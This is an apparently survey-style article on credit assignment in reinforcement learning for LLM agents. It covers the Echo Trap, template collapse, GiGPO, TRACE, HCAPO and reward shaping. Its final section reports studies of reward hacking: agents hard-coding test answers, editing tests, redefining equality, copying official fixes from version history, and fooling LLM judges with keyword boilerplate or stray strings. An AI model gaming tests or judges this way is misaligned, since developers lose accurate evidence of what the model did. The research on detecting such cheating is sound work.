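Turn-level credit can make training worse if it rests on too few attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as a cause of instability in methods that score individual actions, and its correction gives less weight to poorly supported estimates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correction raised success by 5.2 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop over GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state.

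### A few decisive turns

Most turns in a long attempt are routine, such as opening a file, reformatting a command or reading the next page of results, and a slightly different choice would seldom change the outcome. Zhang uses the term *bifurcation point* for a state where the next action, such as choosing a debugging strategy or a search query, has an unusually large effect. These points are rare, and often nobody can recognise them until the attempt is over.

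The decisive action may also be very short. If the agent writes 50,000 tokens and the decisive command has 20, that command makes up 0.04% of the tokens in the update. A harmless 2,000-token summary with the same advantage would make up 4%.

Search attempts often mix useful and useless turns. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes failed attempts that begin with useful searches and bring the agent closer to the answer before a later branch goes wrong. Successful attempts can contain redundant searches and pages opened by accident. Outcome rewards therefore discourage many useful turns and reinforce many useless ones. *ProCAP* (2026) describes the same problem for long agent tasks in general.

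An attempt that has gone wrong can continue for many useless turns. In *Long-MDR* (2026), agents answer research questions from text and images with up to 75 tool interactions. Early in training, attempts with the full limit often ended with many poor actions after the agent had lost the right line of research. A better agent would rarely reach those situations, so learning from these turns helps little. *Long-MDR* therefore started with a lower limit and raised it as the agent improved.

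A decisive turn may also show its effect only much later, when dozens of other actions may have affected the result too. To account for this delay, DistIL's loss includes a term for what follows each token.

### RAGEN and the collapse into repetition

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how training can break down. They used PPO and GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: Bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs; Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle; Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid on which moves can go wrong at random; and WebShop. The model had 3 billion parameters for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the others. Each batch contained 16 attempts from each of eight starting points, with at most five turns per attempt.

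In *RAGEN*, agents improved at first on Bandit and Sokoban, and then their performance collapsed. The Bandit agent reasoned about the options in varied ways early in training, but later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap". Training reinforces a pattern that earned a reward, so the new attempts contain more of it and the agent stops exploring alternatives.

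Warning signs often appeared before the average reward fell. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts dropped sharply around step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. On Bandit with PPO, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, before the average reward peaked at step 120. The gradient spiked around step 170, and runs seldom recovered from such spikes.

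PPO was more stable than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO did better on Frozen Lake, perhaps because its random moves make future rewards hard to predict. Neither method collapsed on WebShop. The model did fairly well on that task before training, which may have made PPO's value model less important.

Zhang's survey links the Echo Trap to sparse rewards in long attempts, but cautions that one study can't establish a general law. The link to length is weak because *RAGEN*'s attempts had at most five turns, and training collapsed into repetition even on a task with only one turn.

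The most effective remedy was to train only on starting points where the agent's rewards varied most. In the Frozen Lake runs with PPO, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from about 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model and loosening PPO's clipping to allow larger increases in a token's probability also helped. Fresh rollouts worked better than reusing each batch for five or ten updates.

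Even with these measures, the agent's written reasoning shrank over 200 training steps, from an average of 66 tokens to 18 on Bandit and from 307 to 90 on Sokoban. Removing the reasoning lowered Sokoban success only from 21.5% to 20.7%. Some successful attempts contained reasoning that didn't match the state of the puzzle, and the outcome reward reinforced it anyway.

A follow-up found a less visible form of collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning varies between attempts at one task but is much the same from task to task. They call this *template collapse*. Entropy, a common measure of how varied a model's outputs are, can miss it, because the variety within each task remains high. The total variety of the reasoning $Z$ over all inputs $X$ splits into two parts:

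$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The last term is the variety for a given input, which trainers usually monitor. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it falls in template collapse. One practical test is to find which of 64 inputs makes a piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning ignores the input, this test finds the right one only 1 time in 64. Across experiments, an estimate of mutual information correlated with final performance at +0.39, while measures of entropy correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, so mutual information is a useful warning sign but does not reliably predict final performance.

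The proposed explanation links this collapse to groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. In such a group, the part of the gradient that comes from the task disappears. Training often also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, and these still change the weights because they don't depend on the reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted inputs into six bins by the variance of their rewards. The task gradient grew steadily with the variance, whereas the gradient from the penalty and the bonus was about the same in every bin.

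A group in which every attempt fails can therefore harm training as well as waste computation. Dropping inputs with low reward variance made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. Developers who have switched off the penalty and the bonus avoid that harm.

### Is an outcome reward really that much worse?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally much harder than learning from a reward at each step. They consider a fixed set of trajectories, each with only its total reward. A learner fits a reward function for individual steps so that its sums match the totals, and then uses the fitted rewards to train a policy. With high probability, the error in estimating the value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

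$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The factor $C$ measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so.

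The bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps, which rules out an exponential disadvantage, but training may still need many trajectories. For a fixed error, $N$ grows as $H^3$, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of trajectories in the bound by 1,000. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be lower.

Errors in the fitted rewards that cancel in one trajectory will show up in another, unless they amount to a constant shift. For example, the learner might overrate the first half of a trajectory by 0.3 and underrate the second half by the same amount. The proof uses the *Markov property*, which means that what follows depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Many different first halves can therefore lead into the same state, followed by many different second halves, and the errors would have to cancel in every combination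 to go unnoticed.

In the simple model with one decisive turn, the number of attempts needed to find that turn depends heavily on the method of analysis. Someone with a record of every choice could cross out each turn where the choice didn't track the outcome. With 100 turns, this has about a 91% chance of leaving only the decisive turn after 11 attempts. The policy gradient needed 99 attempts just for the signal to match the noise. Jia and colleagues similarly attribute any practical gap between outcome and step supervision to the algorithms, not to a lack of information in the data.

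But crossing out turns works only because the same choices recur in every attempt, and this requirement makes the theorem hard to apply to language-model agents. If the state is the entire text so far, as in token-level training, two attempts never share a state again once their texts differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories, which is a much stricter condition. Suppose the old policy chooses one option half the time at each of 50 steps, and the new policy chooses it 90% of the time. If states recur regardless of earlier choices, the largest ratio of new to old probability is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. For the whole trajectory, it is $1.8^{50}$, or about six trillion.

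Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to agents that collect their own data. Their algorithm needs a number of samples that also grows with $H^3$, multiplied by a measure of how widely the possible policies differ in what they visit. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters $d$, but only with $d^2$ if there is a reward after each step. So learning from outcomes can be extremely inefficient on a short task but manageable on a longer one with a more favourable structure.

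Chen, Jia and colleagues' algorithm is very different from GRPO. It searches jointly for a reward function and a value function that fit all past data, and deliberately tries actions that might turn out well. They show that fitting the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the agent may never collect the data that would correct its mistakes. They also describe the joint search as computationally inefficient, and their guarantee doesn't apply to the simpler methods that developers use on large models.

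Some developers train agents on long tasks mainly with outcome rewards and get good results. Composer 2 is one example, although its reward includes more than correctness. *LexiHorizon* relies mostly on the reward for the final answer and adds a small, capped bonus for tool calls. Only attempts that earn some reward for their answer can get the bonus, so an agent gains nothing by searching at length and then answering wrongly.

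These results are compatible with the problems described above because developers choose conditions in which outcome rewards are informative. They start from models that already succeed some of the time, remove tasks that are always solved or always failed, and generate many attempts. Uniform credit makes the update for each turn noisy, but if the updates are right on average, enough attempts can make up for the noise. The method may still be inefficient, and a successful run doesn't show how much less computation better credit assignment would have needed.

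*KLong* also limits the length of its early attempts. The model first learns by imitation from pieces of long trajectories. Reinforcement learning then starts with a short time limit and extends it in stages, using group-relative advantages throughout. *KLong* justifies this schedule by citing sparse rewards, high variance, unstable credit assignment and the resources needed to run every attempt for more than 12 hours.

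## How can single turns be given their own credit?

Enough attempts can make up for giving every turn the same credit, but on long tasks each attempt takes a lot of compute. Methods for turn-level credit are meant to get more information from each attempt, mostly by estimating how much a turn changed the chance of success. The estimate can come from other attempts that passed through the same state, from new attempts started at a saved state, or from a model's predictions.

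### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Agents working on the same task often arrive at the same web page or the same room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. It runs a group of attempts as GRPO does, then collects all the actions that the agent took from the same state. Without division by the standard deviation, which is optional, the advantage of an action is

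$$\hat{A}_t = (R - \mu) + \omega\,(G_t - \mu_s),$$

where $R - \mu$ is the usual comparison of whole attempts, $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed the action, $\mu_s$ is the average of $G$ over all actions taken from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second part.

Suppose eight attempts at the date parser all begin by reading the issue. Four then run the tests and see the error. Two of those four make the correct edit and succeed, and two make the faulty edit and fail. The other four attempts edit the parser without running the tests, and fail. With $\omega = 1$ and no discounting, a failed attempt that contains the faulty edit gets these advantages:

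| Turn | Whole attempt | Same state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2. Runs the tests, gets an error | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3. Makes the faulty edit | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 4–6. Runs one test, updates the changelog, submits | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Half of the attempts that reached turn 3 succeeded, so failing from there counts as −0.5. Every attempt failed after the faulty edit, so the later turns get no further penalty. The useful test run in turn 2 still gets −0.5 in this failed attempt, but it gets +1.5 in each successful one, so it averages +0.5 over the four attempts that ran the tests.

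GiGPO needs no extra rollouts. It finds the matches with a lookup table, which adds less than 0.002% to training time. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, the household simulation, and more than 9% on WebShop, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The method depends on the definition of "same state". *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* describes it as a function that takes two states and decides whether they are equivalent, and someone has to write that function for each environment.<br>

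That 2026 paper uses eight attempts per task. With that many attempts, a strict rule for matching situations may produce few matches, while a loose one may group situations that differ. For example, a rule that compares only what the agent sees puts the correct parser and the faulty one in the same group, because both produce the message "1 test passed".

*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO), by Han and colleagues, addresses this. The method still groups steps by observation, but it gives more weight to steps with a similar context. A frozen language model represents the last few steps, and a short summary records facts such as the number of steps so far and whether the agent has been in its current state before. Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization, a different method with the same initials, treats each turn as an intervention in a causal model.

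Turn 5 of the failed attempt is a changelog entry. Three other attempts received the same message, and two of them succeeded. A plain average of their outcomes gives a baseline of 0.67, so the entry gets a credit of −0.67. If the other attempt with the faulty edit, which also failed, gets 80% of the weight, the baseline drops to 0.2 and the entry gets only −0.2.

A second term, future credit, measures how the estimated value changes over the next two steps. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success was 96.9% with both terms, 91.4% with only the comparison of returns and 84.6% with only future credit. Using plain averages lowered ALFWorld success by 3.7 points. Including other steps from the agent's own attempt in the comparison lowered success by 6.3 points on ALFWorld and 19.0 on WebShop. Later rewards in the same attempt depend on the action being evaluated, so they make a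 poor baseline for it.

### Restarting from a saved state

A trainer can also estimate a turn's credit by saving the sandbox before and after the turn and running several continuations from each saved state. The average reward of the continuations estimates the value of that state, and the turn's credit is the change in value from before the turn to after it. Zhang describes VinePPO, which uses such continuations in mathematics, where the trainer only has to feed the text so far back into the model.

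For the date parser, suppose the trainer runs eight continuations from just before the faulty edit in turn 3, and four succeed. It runs eight more from just after the edit, and one succeeds. The credit for turn 3 is $0.125 - 0.5 = -0.375$. This method doesn't need another attempt to have reached the same state or a model to evaluate the edit. But with so few continuations, the standard error is about 0.21, and halving it would take four times as many continuations.

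Doing this at every turn usually takes too much computation and time. A 64-turn attempt has 63 intermediate states, so running eight continuations from each would add 504 partial attempts, equivalent to roughly 250 full ones if they average half the length. Restoring a container or browser can take seconds to minutes each time, and some actions, such as sending a message to a real customer, can't be undone. Feng and colleagues considered fresh rollouts from every state but rejected them because they would take too much computation.

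Branching at a few selected turns is more practical, as in the method where a critic chooses the suspicious part of a trajectory. Zhang also lists APPO, which searches for influential branch points, and AT²PO, which computes each turn's advantage from a search tree.

### Predicting progress

AgentPRM trains a model to predict the value after each turn, so it doesn't need continuations. In Zhang's account, it learns from the difference between neighbouring predictions:

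$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\right]$$

If the prediction is 0.45 before the faulty edit and 0.15 after it, an update with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and no discounting lowers the earlier prediction to 0.42. Generalized advantage estimation then computes credit from the predictions, as in PPO. Zhang reports that AgentPRM used data eight times as efficiently as a version that labelled turns by running continuations. This compares two ways of training the predictor, so it doesn't show an eightfold gain over GRPO. The predictor can also be wrong, as PPO's value model can.

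IGPO scores a turn by the change in the logarithm of the estimated probability of success:

$$c_t = \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{t+1}) - \log P(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

A turn that lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.15 gets a credit of −1.10, while a correct edit that raised it from 0.45 to 0.90 would get +0.69. The logarithm makes early progress count for more, so a search that raises the probability from 1% to 3% gets the same credit as one that raises it from 30% to 90%. According to Zhang, the probability estimate comes from a trained verifier or the language model itself, and the method is only as good as that estimate.

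TRACE, the method of Tao and colleagues for search agents, avoids estimating success directly. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and computes how probable it finds the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per answer token after $k$ calls, plus a small constant of 0.1. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

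Before the constant is applied, a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of 0.41, while a drop from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. In a test on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B scored 35.5% with this formula, 32.4% with the raw change in log-probability, and 30.0% with GRPO.

A search may return only links, and the agent sees the evidence only when it opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit for the current call and the next two, giving later calls less weight. It adds a fifth of the result to the GRPO advantage. The method requires one extra batched pass through the frozen model, but no extra rollouts or training of another model.

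Unlike GiGPO, TRACE can learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because it uses the correct answer to identify searches that brought the agent closer. But this requires a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the same probability would measure progress on a patch spanning several files, where many solutions may be correct.

### Reading credit from probabilities

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask whether an action looks more likely once the outcome is known. Their method, HCAPO, is based on the ratio

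$$\rho_t = \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(\text{success} \mid h_t)}.$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. For the correct edit, the ratio is $0.90/0.45 = 2$, and its logarithm is the +0.69 that IGPO would give.

HCAPO estimates the ratio by putting the successful outcome in the model's prompt and rescoring the actions the agent took. The procedure in the paper doesn't generate alternative continuations, although Zhang says it does. An action's score is its average probability per token, and the ratio is that score divided by the mean score over the attempt. HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the discounted reward, standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

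That denominator is a rough substitute for the action's original probability. Suppose the model with the outcome in its prompt gives a routine command a score of 0.95 and the correct edit 0.60, with a mean of 0.80. The ratios are then 1.19 and 0.75, so the routine command gets more credit. This would happen even if knowing the outcome had doubled the edit's probability and not changed the command's. HCAPO limits this problem by ignoring negative hindsight scores in successful attempts. In failed attempts the reward is zero, so the ratio has no effect and HCAPO can't single out the faulty edit in turn 3.

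With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO reached a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. *GraphHCA* (2026) reports that HCAPO spends about 10 seconds on credit assignment, the longest of the methods it compares. It proposes estimating the success probabilities on the right-hand side of the formula instead, which needs one number per state and no extra pass.

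iStar reads credit from a model trained on preferences between successful and failed attempts. Zhang explains that it compares the model's log-probability ratios turn by turn, using the link between DPO and advantages. Suppose the log-ratios from turn 3 onwards in the failed date-parser attempt are −2.4, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the faulty edit gets −0.24 and no later turn gets less than −0.03. iStar combines such turn scores with token-level ones. It needs no human labels for turns and no restarts, but a habit that happens to be common in failed attempts will also get a low score. Zhang rates the evidence for iStar and IGPO as limited but suggestive, and the evidence for GiGPO, AgentPRM and HCAPO as strong within their own studies.

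### When turn rewards change the goal

Adding rewards for single turns can change which policy has the highest expected reward. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for success and adds 0.05 for each turn that a critic rates as sound. An agent that takes six sound turns and succeeds 90% of the time receives $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$ on average. An agent that rereads files for 40 turns, all rated sound, and succeeds 40% of the time receives $0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4$, so training would favour it. Rewarding each test that starts to pass has a similar flaw, since an agent could break and repair the same test repeatedly.

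Potential-based shaping avoids this. The trainer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

to the reward at each turn. Breaking a test now costs as much as repairing it earns, apart from discounting. Over an attempt of $T$ turns, the discounted sum of these terms is $\gamma^T\Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_1)$, because everything in between cancels. If the trainer sets the potential to zero when the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(h_1)$ remains. It is the same for every policy that starts from this task, so the best policy stays the best. Tao and colleagues credit this idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

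The potential must be zero at the end of the episode so that shaping doesn't reward partial success. Suppose the potential is the share of the ten date-parser tests that pass, with no discounting. It starts at 0.8 and rises to 0.9 after the faulty edit or 1.0 after the correct one. Resetting it to zero on the last turn subtracts 0.9 or 1.0, so the shaping rewards total −0.8 in both cases. Without that subtraction, the failed attempt would keep a bonus of 0.1 as partial credit. But the guarantee doesn't make the potential informative. The faulty edit still gets an immediate reward of +0.1, and the agent learns that it was a mistake only from what follows.

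TRACE's one-step credits cancel in the same way, so an agent can't increase their sum by going in circles. But TRACE doesn't set the final value to zero, and it credits each call with only the next few changes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. An agent could earn credit for a transcript that makes the correct answer obvious and then answer wrongly. The outcome reward is meant to discourage this. When Tao and colleagues gave turn credit too much weight, the BrowseComp-Plus score fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. With the longest look-ahead they tried, it fell to 28.9%, below GRPO.

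Comparisons with other attempts that reached the same state are safer in this respect. Without discounting or division by the standard deviation, the average from those attempts is just a baseline, so a poor match between states adds noise without changing the goal. Discounting introduces a preference for quick success. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their future credit also rewards being near the end of a successful attempt.

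### From household tasks to long research

ALFWorld and WebShop suit state matching because they are small and their states recur. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, successful attempts averaged 8.7 steps on ALFWorld and 5.1 on WebShop. Tao and colleagues ran GiGPO on research tasks with up to 60 tool calls, and so did Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, on tasks of similar difficulty. The table gives success rates or accuracy in percent:

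| Task | Model | GRPO | GiGPO | New method | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.3 | 83.9 | 96.9 | Han and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.0 | 92.2 | 97.4 | Han and colleagues |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.5 | 67.4 | 75.0 | Han and colleagues |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9 | 74.7 | 79.4 | Han and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 | Tao and colleagues |
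| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 | Tao and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 | Yin and colleagues |
| GAIA | Gemma 4 E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 | Yin and colleagues |

GiGPO beat GRPO in all four comparisons on short tasks but only one of five on research tasks. On GAIA it did worse than the untrained model, which scored 23.4%. Agents trained with GiGPO also searched less. The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 6.7 turns on BrowseComp-Plus and never opened a document that contained the needed evidence. The discount may have contributed by favouring short attempts, but neither team tested that. Both teams were promoting other methods, and Tao and colleagues trained each model once, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but a gain on ALFWorld is still weak evidence for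 a gain on research tasks.

Self-Credit loosens the matching. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary of its work and cites the turns that mattered. The trainer then looks for similar turns in the other attempts, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents, and multiplies the GRPO advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit by default. It gets more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and none if a failed attempt cites one too.
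- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets extra blame only if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary advantage. The extra blame matters most. Without it, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 47.0% to 34.9% with the 32-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 26.5% with the smaller one. The smaller model learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. With randomly chosen citations, accuracy was 38.6% for the larger model and 32.5% for the smaller one. Because the weights multiply the GRPO advantage, a group in which every attempt fails still gives no training signal.

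Turn credit explains only part of the gap between Self-Credit and GRPO in the table, since Self-Credit's summaries also let the agent work for longer. SUPO is a better comparison because it also uses summaries but gives every turn the same credit. With the larger model, SUPO scored 36.9% and used about as many turns as Self-Credit (41 and 39, respectively). Self-Credit scored about 10 points higher, averaged over three training runs. The test set has only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points.

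Han and colleagues' headline results with the smaller model need a similar adjustment. They tested two versions of their method, one of which also includes the GRPO advantage, and with this model each version did better on one benchmark. Neither version beat G2PO, an earlier method that links matched states into a graph, on both. The version that scored 96.9% on ALFWorld got 68.8% on WebShop, where G2PO got 71.6%. The other version scored 75.0% on WebShop but 91.9% on ALFWorld, where G2PO got 94.0%. With the larger model, the version without the GRPO advantage beat G2PO on both benchmarks.

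### Checking the credit itself

Zhang audited what 42 papers on credit assignment report. The sample isn't random, but the gaps are large:

| What the audit looked for | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for whole attempts | 40 |
| A test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget as the baseline | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| The extra cost as a number | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
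| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most papers show that their method beat a baseline, but fewer than half show that it did so under equal conditions. Tao and colleagues kept the model, data, tools and outcome reward the same for all their own training runs. Han and colleagues used the same number of rollouts for nearly all the group-based methods they reran. Neither comparison holds total computing time equal, so neither shows whether better credit helps more than extra rollouts. Zhang found no paper that answers this question systematically, and expects precise credit to help more as tasks get longer.

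According to Zhang, evaluations of these methods have typically used attempts of 5 to 30 turns. TRACE and Self-Credit use longer attempts, but on research questions. The methods remain largely untested on software tasks with 50 to 100 turns or more, where attempts are harder to match because two of them seldom leave a repository in the same state.

A higher score also doesn't prove that the method found the right turns. Yin and colleagues compared the agent's citations with the searches that had found relevant documents. With the larger model, the citations had an F1 score of about 60, compared with 43 for citing every turn. This is useful evidence, but finding a relevant document is a proxy for causing success. Chen and colleagues warn that training signals and evaluations can share assumptions about progress, in which case agreement between them proves little.

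Restarts would be a stronger check, but none of the three recent papers compared above reports using them. They would be practical in a simulation such as ALFWorld. A team could take 100 scored turns, restart from just before each one, and run 16 continuations with the original action and 16 with an alternative. This would require 3,200 partial attempts, while each training run by Han and colleagues used 19,200 full ones.

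## How do agents exploit tests and critics?

Accurate credit assignment doesn't help if the reward goes to the wrong behaviour. Suppose the date-parser agent finds the test file and makes the parser return the expected answer for each input listed there. The tests pass even though the parser still fails on other dates, so a perfect method for assigning credit would reinforce the turn in which the agent hard-coded the answers.

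Agents that exploit tests are reward hacking, and they can exploit other sources of reward too. An agent can sway a judge by how it describes its work, or collect turn-level rewards for turns that only look like progress.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to get higher scores from a judge of the agent's rationales. The judge strongly favoured certain keywords, and the optimiser made the agent open every rationale with the same boilerplate, full of those words. This raised the score without adding any content. The optimiser changed only the prompt, but weight updates could exploit the same preference.

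### How training finds a loophole

A policy-gradient update contains no information about why an attempt scored well. If the policy happens to produce a fake answer and the judge accepts it, the update makes that answer more likely in the next batch.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this process on mathematics problems, using GRPO with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, Lyu and colleagues estimated how often the starting policy wrote each such string ($\hat{p}$) and how often the judge wrongly accepted it (its false-positive rate, FPR). With $N$ answers per training step, the string's *exposure* is

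$$N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start. With 256 answers per step, a string that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three.

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first string it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that string also had the highest false-positive rate in only six. Auditing the judge alone would therefore often have identified the wrong loophole. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict exploitation either. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

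All the exploitation happened on problems that the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight tries. An accepted fake solution to such a problem is often the only rewarded answer in its group, and GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. The hard tasks that give GRPO a useful signal can therefore also reinforce the use of loopholes most strongly.

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues planted the strings in its earlier fine-tuning data because it almost never wrote them on its own. Three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the study is better evidence about which loophole a policy ends up exploiting than about how often it finds one unaided. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected on coding problems,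 possibly because Qwen 3 models don't readily apply a hack from one problem to another.

### Stronger agents and impossible tasks

Stronger agents can carry out exploits that weaker ones can't. Cursor reports that in one of Composer 2.5's training tasks, the model found a leftover Python type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor doesn't report how often such workarounds occurred.

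It is usually hard to prove that an agent cheated, because it may have passed the tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests to contradict the task description. For example, a test might require `is_prime(7)` to return false. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and report faulty tests, so an agent that passes must have cheated.

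GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one expected value in a SWE-bench test had been changed, but only 2.9% of similar tasks built from the shorter LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions prohibited. Others wrote a special case for the test input or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

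Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case in the code, and agents wrote 16 of the 55 before running any tests. The tools and prompts differed from those of 2025, so these rates don't show a trend.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating on ordinary benchmarks by auditing 3,810 passing attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software issues, the most common exploit was to find the official fix in the repository's version history. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed violation:

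| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Differences in which tasks the models passed don't fully explain the recent drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%. But access to the version history and the internet may have differed between runs, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that training techniques, including alignment training, strongly affect cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Greater ability makes more exploits possible but doesn't determine whether a model uses them.

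Cheating can also spread through text in the prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

SDPO, a self-distillation method, puts successful attempts from the same group in the teacher's prompt. If one of them passed by special-casing the tests, the teacher might favour the same trick. Vaid didn't train any models, so this risk is still untested.

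### Turns that only look like progress

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied rewards for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up these rewards, so high-scoring steps can make up for a bad one. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum.

The critic's labels for the failed date-parser attempt were 1, 1, −1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. If the agent also rereads four files and the critic rates each of those turns as sound, the sum rises to 6, although the bug is still there. The lowest score is −1 either way. PURE implements this by reweighting each step's reward $r_i$:

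$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

With a small $T$, such as 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the weighted rewards add up to roughly that score and existing code that sums rewards still works. The low score counts against every step up to and including the worst one, but hardly affects later steps.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of its step scores collapsed at training step 25, when the model wrote high-scoring "thinking" steps instead of solving the problems. Training on the lowest step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. The resulting model averages 48.3% across five benchmarks (the paper gives 49.3%), the same as a model trained with answer checks alone.

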